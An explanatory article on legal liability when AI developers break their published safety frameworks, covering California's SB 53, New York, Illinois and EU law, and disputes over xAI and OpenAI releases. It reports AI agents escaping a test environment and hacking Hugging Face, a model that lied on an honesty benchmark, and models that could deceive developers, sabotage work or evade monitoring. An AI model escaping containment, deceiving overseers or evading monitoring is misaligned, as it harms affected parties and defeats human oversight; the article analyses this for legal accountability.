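# Can AI developers be held liable for breaking their own safety commitments?

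## Safety commitments and the kinds of legal liability

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents, generally called safety frameworks, in which they state what dangers they test for, which protections they will apply and when they will hold a model back. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Safety frameworks are the most detailed kind of safety commitment, a term that covers any public promise a developer makes about safety, including a pledge to a government or a statement in the report that accompanies a new model.

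The companies made most of these promises voluntarily. Whether anyone can hold them to a promise in court depends on the promise, what the company knew when it broke it, and the jurisdiction. American law matters most because most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States.

### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework has four parts. Capability thresholds describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous, and each threshold has required safeguards. Decision rules specify who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. An amendment procedure governs changes to the document. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) has published a template with sample wording for a hypothetical developer, which it drew mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

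For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a biological threshold called High, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the help that tools offered in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff run automated tests and send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The committee also reads a separate report on the planned safeguards and recommends deployment, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. If a model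 reaches the higher Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level.

OpenAI also allows itself to loosen these requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

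The requirement that safeguards come before deployment is firm, but the committee judges how much protection is enough. OpenAI warns that the safeguards it lists are illustrations, not a definitive checklist. Even the finding that a model has crossed a threshold rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores.

A numerical threshold can leave just as much room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97 by the summer of 2026, but most of the researchers concerned at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based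 on forecasts about future models that it has not published. An outsider who wanted to prove that the company declared this too late or too early would have little evidence without a court order for documents.

Frameworks also change often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, which is much less of a commitment than a promise to pause.

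Changes to a commitment matter because whether a developer has breached it depends on the wording in force at the time of the conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, but that applies only to later tests, so the earlier round was still late. A lawsuit over three days seems unlikely, and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that released a dangerous model in March and rewrote its framework in April.

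### How the promises arose

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have models tested before release, partly by outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They intended the pledges to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Anthropic published its first safety policy that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a framework it called a "living document". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, 16 companies formally committed to developing and publishing such frameworks. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act in part to these company documents. As a result, a developer may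 now have two frameworks. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework because SB 53 requires it, alongside its voluntary policy.

By the second half of 2026, the developers were moving beyond their written safety frameworks. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On September 1, it designated a model as Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In November, it described a new series of safety reviews, from training through to public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), and confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release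 of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). That announcement is also a safety commitment, although it appeared in an essay.

On the same day, Amodei asked for legislation that would let regulators block releases and even internal training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, although they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. Rost uses a definition of accountability that requires some body to be able to impose consequences for poor performance. A promise alone gives nobody outside the company that power, so it has to come from the law, as it would under the legislation Amodei requested.

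### Four kinds of liability

Legal consequences take four main forms, which differ in who can start the case and how sure the court must be. People who say that a company "broke the law" often don't distinguish between them.

In most civil cases in the United States, the plaintiff must prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely true than not. English lawyers call the same standard the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is far more demanding, though courts refuse to put a percentage on it. A defendant acquitted of a crime can therefore still be held liable for the same act in a civil case. A Los Angeles jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the same two deaths.

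| Kind of liability | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A government, usually through an attorney general or an agency | That the company violated a statute that carries the penalty; under some statutes, also that it did so knowingly | Preponderance of the evidence | The company pays the government; there is no conviction |
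| Private damages | The person or business that suffered the loss | That the company owed the claimant a duty or had a contract, broke it, and so caused a loss | Preponderance of the evidence | The company pays the claimant |
| Court order (injunction) | A government or a private party | A past or threatened violation; a private party must usually also show that money would not repair the harm | Preponderance of the evidence, and then the judge's discretion | The company must do something or stop doing it |
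| Criminal conviction | A public prosecutor | The forbidden act, the mental state that the offence requires and, for some offences, a resulting harm | Beyond a reasonable doubt | A fine for the company; fines or prison for individuals |

These kinds of liability can overlap. In a suit for damages, a jury can sometimes add punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Many states then require "clear and convincing" evidence of especially bad conduct, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. A court order can also lead to punishment. If a judge orders a developer to keep a safeguard running and the developer switches it off, the developer is in contempt of court, which can bring fines or jail even if breaking the original promise carried no penalty.

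Europe differs mainly in who enforces the law. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model without a court order, and the developer must go to court to challenge the fine. In England a private person can start a criminal prosecution, although the public prosecutor may take the case over and stop it.

A single release might lead to a penalty suit by a state, damages claims by customers and an order against further sales, even if no one committed a crime.

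### What the company had in mind

The mental state behind an act, which lawyers call mens rea, often determines which kind of liability is available. The example of a landlord who controls the heating in a block of flats can illustrate the six main terms.

A landlord who shuts off the heating in January to drive out a tenant acts with *intent*, because making the tenant cold is part of her plan. If she instead shuts it off to replace a valve, aware that the tenant will be cold until evening, she does not want that result but has *knowledge* of it. Knowledge in this sense concerns facts, so she acts knowingly even if she has never heard of the housing code. If the city has told her in writing that the code forbids winter shut-offs and she goes ahead anyway, she also acts *willfully*, which usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Under some civil statutes, however, courts accept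 recklessness as willful.

*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A landlord is reckless if she smells gas near the boiler, understands that it might explode, and leaves it running over the weekend to save the call-out fee. She is *negligent* if she never has the boiler inspected and the danger never crosses her mind, although a reasonably careful landlord would have thought of it.

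*Motive* is a person's reason for acting. One landlord turns off the heating to save money, and another does it to keep a leak away from the wiring. Both intend to turn it off, and both know which tenants will be cold. People tend to confuse motive with intent in everyday speech, and a company that breaks a promise for a good cause will be tempted to do the same, even though it may have fully intended to break the promise.

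How much of this a claimant must prove depends on the claim. Many civil-penalty statutes require no particular mental state, an ordinary injury suit requires negligence, and most serious crimes require recklessness or worse. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of attribution, which treat the acts and knowledge of certain people as the company's.

### The example company

A fictional American developer, the example company, illustrates how the kinds of liability differ. In its framework, the company promises not to deploy any model above its biological-weapons threshold without a real-time filter that blocks requests for help with such weapons. Its tests place a new model above the threshold, but it deploys the model without the filter in one of four ways.

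- Case 1: The executives know the test results and know that the filter is off. The filter slows the product and would cost sales, so they launch without it and publish a report on the model as though the filter were running.
- Case 2: The company gives the model to a few hundred business customers as a trial. The framework contains no definition of "deploy". The staff responsible sincerely read the word as meaning release to the general public, and conclude that the promise does not yet apply.
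- Case 3: On the day of the launch the company announces that it is breaking its promise. An epidemic is spreading, the filter also blocks the vaccine researchers who need the model, and the company says that waiting would cost more lives than it saved.
- Case 4: Everything happens as in case 1. A customer then uses the model while making a toxin, and people are hurt.

The company in case 3 knows as much as the company in case 1 and intends the same launch, so any legal difference between the two cases must come from its motive or its openness. In case 2, the company knows the physical facts but not that its promise covers them, and a court might still find that it read its own document carelessly. The injuries in case 4 add new claimants and possibly new crimes, but they don't change what the executives knew or intended. Claimants and prosecutors would also have to prove that the filter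 would have stopped the customer.

The broken promise is not in itself a crime in any of the four cases. Neither American nor English law has a general offence of breaking a promise, and most broken promises do not even support a civil claim. Punishing the company or making it pay requires a further legal ground. That ground could be a statute that obliges a developer to follow its own framework, as SB 53 does in California; deception of the public, the theory behind lawsuits that states brought in 2026; deception of investors; a contract; a duty of care to the people who were hurt; or a false statement to an official. The need for a further ground should be tested against each body of law. Case 1 is the hardest test, because a prosecutor would still have to identify a specific offence even though the company knew, profited and lied.

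## Laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

California was the first American state to legally require AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the requirement has applied to the largest developers since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect later. The European Union can also fine a developer, but for failing to control the risk itself, with the broken promise serving mainly as evidence of that failure. All of these penalties are civil or administrative, so an executive who knowingly breaks a framework commits no crime under these provisions.

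### The duty to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers every "frontier developer" but requires only "large frontier developers" to write, publish and comply with a framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

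The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The statute covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

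The statute doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. A developer must describe its thresholds but chooses where to set them. It must also do what it promises, so a developer that promises only to consider running a filter has to consider it but doesn't have to run one.

Requiring a developer to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic made the opposite argument when it supported SB 53, writing that without the bill, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Both effects are plausible, because the law makes it harder to ignore a promise quietly but also makes a specific promise riskier than a vague one. A developer can still weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute doesn't expressly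 require it to publish before the change takes effect.

A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the steps the developer took to follow its framework. Under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In case 2, the example company's trial customers are probably using the model for their own work. If so, the company would have to publish a report, even if its staff understood "deploy" differently in the framework.

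### False statements and good faith

SB 53 separately prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

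The good-faith exception protects only statements. It doesn't cover the duty to comply with the framework, and the penalty provision doesn't require proof that the developer knew of or intended the breach.

In case 1, the company has both broken its framework and made a false statement about it. In case 2, the company could argue that any claim of compliance was honest and reasonable, but even if that argument succeeds, the state can still seek a penalty for the missing filter. In case 3, the company avoids the false-statement violation because it made an open announcement, but the announcement doesn't excuse the launch.

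### A civil penalty that only the Attorney General can seek

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The provision imposes a "civil penalty", which the state can recover only through a civil action brought by the Attorney General. District attorneys cannot use the provision to prosecute anyone, injured customers cannot use it to claim damages, and no one can use it to stop a release.

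California nearly adopted a much harsher law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The Attorney General could also have sought court orders and punitive damages.

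SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty provision covers only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this penalty. The statute leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state could still sue under deception law, as it did with OpenAI.

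The Attorney General can use these powers only after learning of the breach, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, the only private claim the statute creates. The final amendments removed this protection for contractors, so an outside tester who discovers that the filter is off has less legal protection than an employee. The statute also helps preserve evidence by requiring a developer that redacts parts of a published document to keep the full version for five years.

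### The drafts that graded penalties by knowledge

Earlier versions of SB 53 distinguished knowing violations from unknowing ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the bill at one stage set a higher maximum penalty for "willful or reckless" violations, with the dollar amounts still blank. The committee's amendments replaced this wording with a scale based on both knowledge and danger, meaning a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk.

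| Type of violation | Maximum in the July 2025 draft | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous | $1 million for the first, $10 million for each later one | $1 million |

Legislators removed the penalty scale from SB 53 in the amendments of September 5, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in a second analysis that month, including the good-faith exception and the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also noted that the bill no longer required independent audits starting in 2030. Summaries that list penalties of $10,000 or $10 million under SB 53 describe the July draft.

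The committee correctly called the result much more lenient than SB 1047, but the September amendments were harsher on developers in some respects. They cut the maximum penalty for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation by 90%, but raised the maximum for an honest paperwork mistake from $10,000 to $1 million and removed the developer's 30 days to correct it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the higher penalty and the loss of the correction period. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which the legislature did not grant.

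Knowledge may still affect the amount of the penalty, since the amount depends on severity, which the statute doesn't define. The Attorney General could argue that a deliberate breach is more severe than a careless one. A developer could answer that legislators considered a penalty scale based on knowledge and rejected it. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, because removing fixed tiers doesn't stop a judge from considering what the executives knew. Either way, the company in case 2 faces the same maximum penalty as the company in case 1.

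### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it has maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for subsequent ones, according to a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximums of $10 million and $30 million that still circulate come from the version the legislature first passed in 2025. The Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law, but it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

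Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register and follow the whistleblower rules from that date, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

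The audit requirement is new in American law. Every year, a large frontier developer must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor may see unredacted documents and must report and explain any material deviation. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General.

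In case 1, the Illinois audit would matter more than the difference between $1 million and $3 million. California's Attorney General might never learn that the filter was off. An Illinois auditor would have a right to the relevant records, so the executives would have to deceive the auditor as well as the public to keep it secret.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the European market, whether or not they have made any promises. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

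The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, implement it and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta declined. A signatory that ignores its framework doesn't automatically break the Act, since it might have controlled the risk in another way. It would have to demonstrate how, though, and its framework could count against it as evidence of what it had considered necessary.

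Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that infringes its duties "intentionally or negligently", up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and it also takes into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. It can separately fine a provider for misleading it in reply to a formal request for information, and it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026.

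European law therefore requires at least negligence, while California's requires no fault. The company in case 2 could be liable in Europe because a careful company would have checked what "deploy" meant, and in California because the filter was missing.

| Law | Duty | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it; make no materially false or misleading statements | None for a breach; statements that are both honest and reasonable are exempt | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
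| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Publish a framework; issue transparency reports; report incidents | None listed by Latham & Watkins | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for subsequent ones | State Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework and comply with it; undergo an annual audit | None listed by Latham & Watkins | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for subsequent ones | State Attorney General | January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |
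| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk; the Code of Practice is one way to show this | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2, 2025 for the duties; August 2, 2026 for fines |

### Promises to a government

A developer can also bind itself by agreement. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Because the change affected a charity's assets, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. California recorded its conditions in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware in a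 statement of no objection.

Under these terms, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own criteria. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of significant changes in its governance.

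These undertakings concern who decides and on what grounds, and they don't make every sentence of the Preparedness Framework a term of the agreement. If OpenAI skipped a test that its framework requires and the committee knowingly approved the release, the company might have broken SB 53 without breaching the undertakings. If executives hid the missing test from the committee, they would have undermined the committee's power, which the attorneys general had insisted on.

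Neither state can collect SB 53's $1 million penalty solely for breach of an undertaking. An attorney general would instead ask a civil court to order OpenAI to honour the terms, relying on the agreement and on the state's general authority to supervise charities. Disobeying that order would be contempt. Delaware opened an inquiry in 2026, but an inquiry gathers facts and does not by itself establish a breach.

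Unlike these laws, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that major technology companies had signed it with President Trump to "self-police" their AI development, through measures such as internal controls and an outside auditor. A company that signs and then does nothing has broken no enforceable obligation to the federal government. But it would be taking a risk in California if it claimed to be following the accord, because SB 53 covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks, including a false claim to have hired an auditor for them.

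### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override much of this state law, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to replace them with a national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

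Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Congress has not passed it. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created only a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

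State enforcement could continue under a federal standard. California's emergency services agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can similarly satisfy the state's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard in the absence of federal action, since developers operate the same models everywhere.

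### What case 1 would cost

Suppose the example company has annual revenue of $10 billion and launches its model without the filter. The maximum penalty in each state depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation.

A cautious court would find two violations, one for launching without the filter, which broke the company's framework, and one for publishing a false report. A more aggressive Attorney General could allege four. The false report might violate two separate bans, one on misstating compliance with the framework and one on misstating how the company manages catastrophic risk. It might also fail to qualify as a compliant transparency report, which is a separate item in the list of penalties. The company could reply that the state was charging it three times for the same false report.

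The Attorney General might also argue that the company commits a new violation every day it leaves the filter off. The strongest evidence against this is a nearby section of the same code, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, which enforces a separate law on AI transparency and expressly counts each day of violation as a discrete violation, at $5,000. SB 53 has no such clause, and a court would probably infer that the legislature left it out on purpose. Daily counting would also produce enormous penalties under SB 53, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation.

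| Method of counting | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two violations | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Four violations | $4 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One violation per day for 90 days | $90 million | $268 million | $268 million |

The figures for New York and Illinois assume that courts there would recognise the same violations and allow $3 million for each one after the first. If "subsequent" means a violation that follows an earlier judgment, all the violations in a first lawsuit would carry the $1 million maximum, and the New York and Illinois totals would fall to California's. A launch in December 2026 exposes the company to penalties only in California, one in 2027 adds New York, and one in 2028 adds Illinois. For two violations, the combined maximum rises from $2 million to $6 million and then to $10 million.

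Counting violations by victim would raise the maximum penalty even further. In 1973 the California Supreme Court decided in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, that violations of the state's false-advertising law should be counted by the number of people who received the misrepresentations. The maximum penalty under that law was $2,500 per violation. If a court applied the same method to SB 53 and a thousand customers had read the false report, the maximum would be $1 billion. That seems very unlikely, because a judge would have to treat one published document as a thousand severe violations, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would be an obstacle.

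This argument mostly doesn't arise in Europe, where the maximum fine is a share of turnover. If the company sells the model there and has turnover equivalent to €10 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million, however many false sentences the report contains. The actual fine would depend on the gravity and duration of the infringement.

A California court would most likely count two violations, which would make the maximum penalty $2 million, less than two hours of the company's revenue. If the filter would have cost the company in case 1 more than $2 million in sales, the company would make more money by leaving it out and paying the full penalty.

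## What counts as a breach

To collect a penalty for a broken framework, California has to show that the developer departed from it. This is fairly easy if the framework contains a definite promise. It is harder if the promise was unclear and the developer read it narrowly, and close to impossible if the developer amended the promise before acting or worded it so loosely that no conduct could break it.

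### A clear limit: xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually precise limit. The company promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies. Another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, spotted the discrepancy, and The Information reported it the week Newsom signed SB 53.

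xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That would be a good answer if the policy had exempted coding models, but in Gallagher's account the limit had no such exception. She adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. If her account is right, xAI wasn't interpreting an unclear word. It was adding an exception after it had missed the target.

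Even so, the state can't penalise xAI under SB 53 for the release itself, because the duty to comply with a framework began four months later, on January 1, 2026. If xAI still offered the model after that date, the state could try to argue that this was a continuing breach.

### An unclear promise: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The dispute is about which safeguards that rating required.

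The framework has a table with one column for the risks each threshold creates and another for the safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to require protection against misuse "for external deployment" and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Large-scale internal deployment is the only condition OpenAI attached to them in that column.

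In the risk column, however, OpenAI described a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model with both abilities might escape the company's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk.

According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project claimed that the High rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the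 intended meaning in future versions.

The same report makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had the safeguards anyway. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The case therefore depends mostly on what the table means.

The Midas Project has the better reading. Both deployment entries in the safeguards column state their own conditions, so a reader would expect any condition about autonomy to appear there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz both said they found nothing ambiguous in the text. The best evidence for OpenAI is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter written before the dispute began by someone with no stake in it. The post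 lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but adds the word "probably".

OpenAI could lose even on its own reading. It admitted that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and that it relied on both substitutes and its internal experts' judgement. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Mowshowitz argues in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company unable to rule out a dangerous capability must assume the model has it. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, treating the model as High without definitive proof. But it described this as a precaution, and a court might not find that OpenAI therefore had a duty to do the same for autonomy.

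The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. The disputed safeguards concern use inside the company, and an explanation published on launch day came after its engineers had used early versions of the model to debug its own training. OpenAI could still argue that this earlier use was not "large-scale", though that term has its own problems.

Google faced a similar question a week later. It had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A jump of that size looks material whichever model Deep Think ran on. The harder question is whether Google's additional, unpublished tests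 satisfied the commitment.

### What the Attorney General has done since

In February 2026 the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. The same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building expertise through an AI oversight programme and was still watching OpenAI's safety practices, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His office has announced no SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

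California acted after a different incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

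The choice probably has to do with remedies. Under SB 53, the state can seek only a penalty, but in this suit Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The choice also means a court could decide this case without settling what the table in the Preparedness Framework meant.

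### Who should resolve an ambiguity

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute like this before a model is released. The developer decides what its promise means, releases the model, and learns whether a judge agrees only if the Attorney General sues. From 2028, Illinois auditors will provide an earlier outside opinion, although the developer will pay for it.

A judge would have to choose how to read the unclear words. One option is the contract-law rule of *contra proferentem*, under which a court reads a term against the party that caused the uncertainty if every other method of interpretation has failed to resolve it. At first sight, the case for using the rule here is strong, because a developer writes its framework alone, knows better than anyone what it meant, and can fix an unclear sentence whenever it likes. If the developer could also choose the meaning afterwards,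 it would benefit from its own unclear writing.

But the rule exists mainly to protect the other party to a bargain, and a penalty is a punishment. Criminal courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. A court may hesitate to extend that principle to a civil penalty, especially when the defendant wrote the unclear words. However, SB 53 requires no proof of fault for a broken framework, so reading every doubt against the developer would penalise companies that had honestly and reasonably understood their promise differently.

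It would be fairer to ask what a reasonable reader would have understood the commitment to mean at the time of the conduct. Under that test, an explanation the company published beforehand would carry much more weight than a meaning it never wrote down. OpenAI would probably lose on the wording of its table, but it would get a fair hearing, and the judge could set a lighter penalty for a sincere misreading.

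### Amending the promise first

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting the table before its staff used the model widely. SB 53 lets developers make such changes without anyone's approval. It requires them to publish a justification but sets no standard for its quality.

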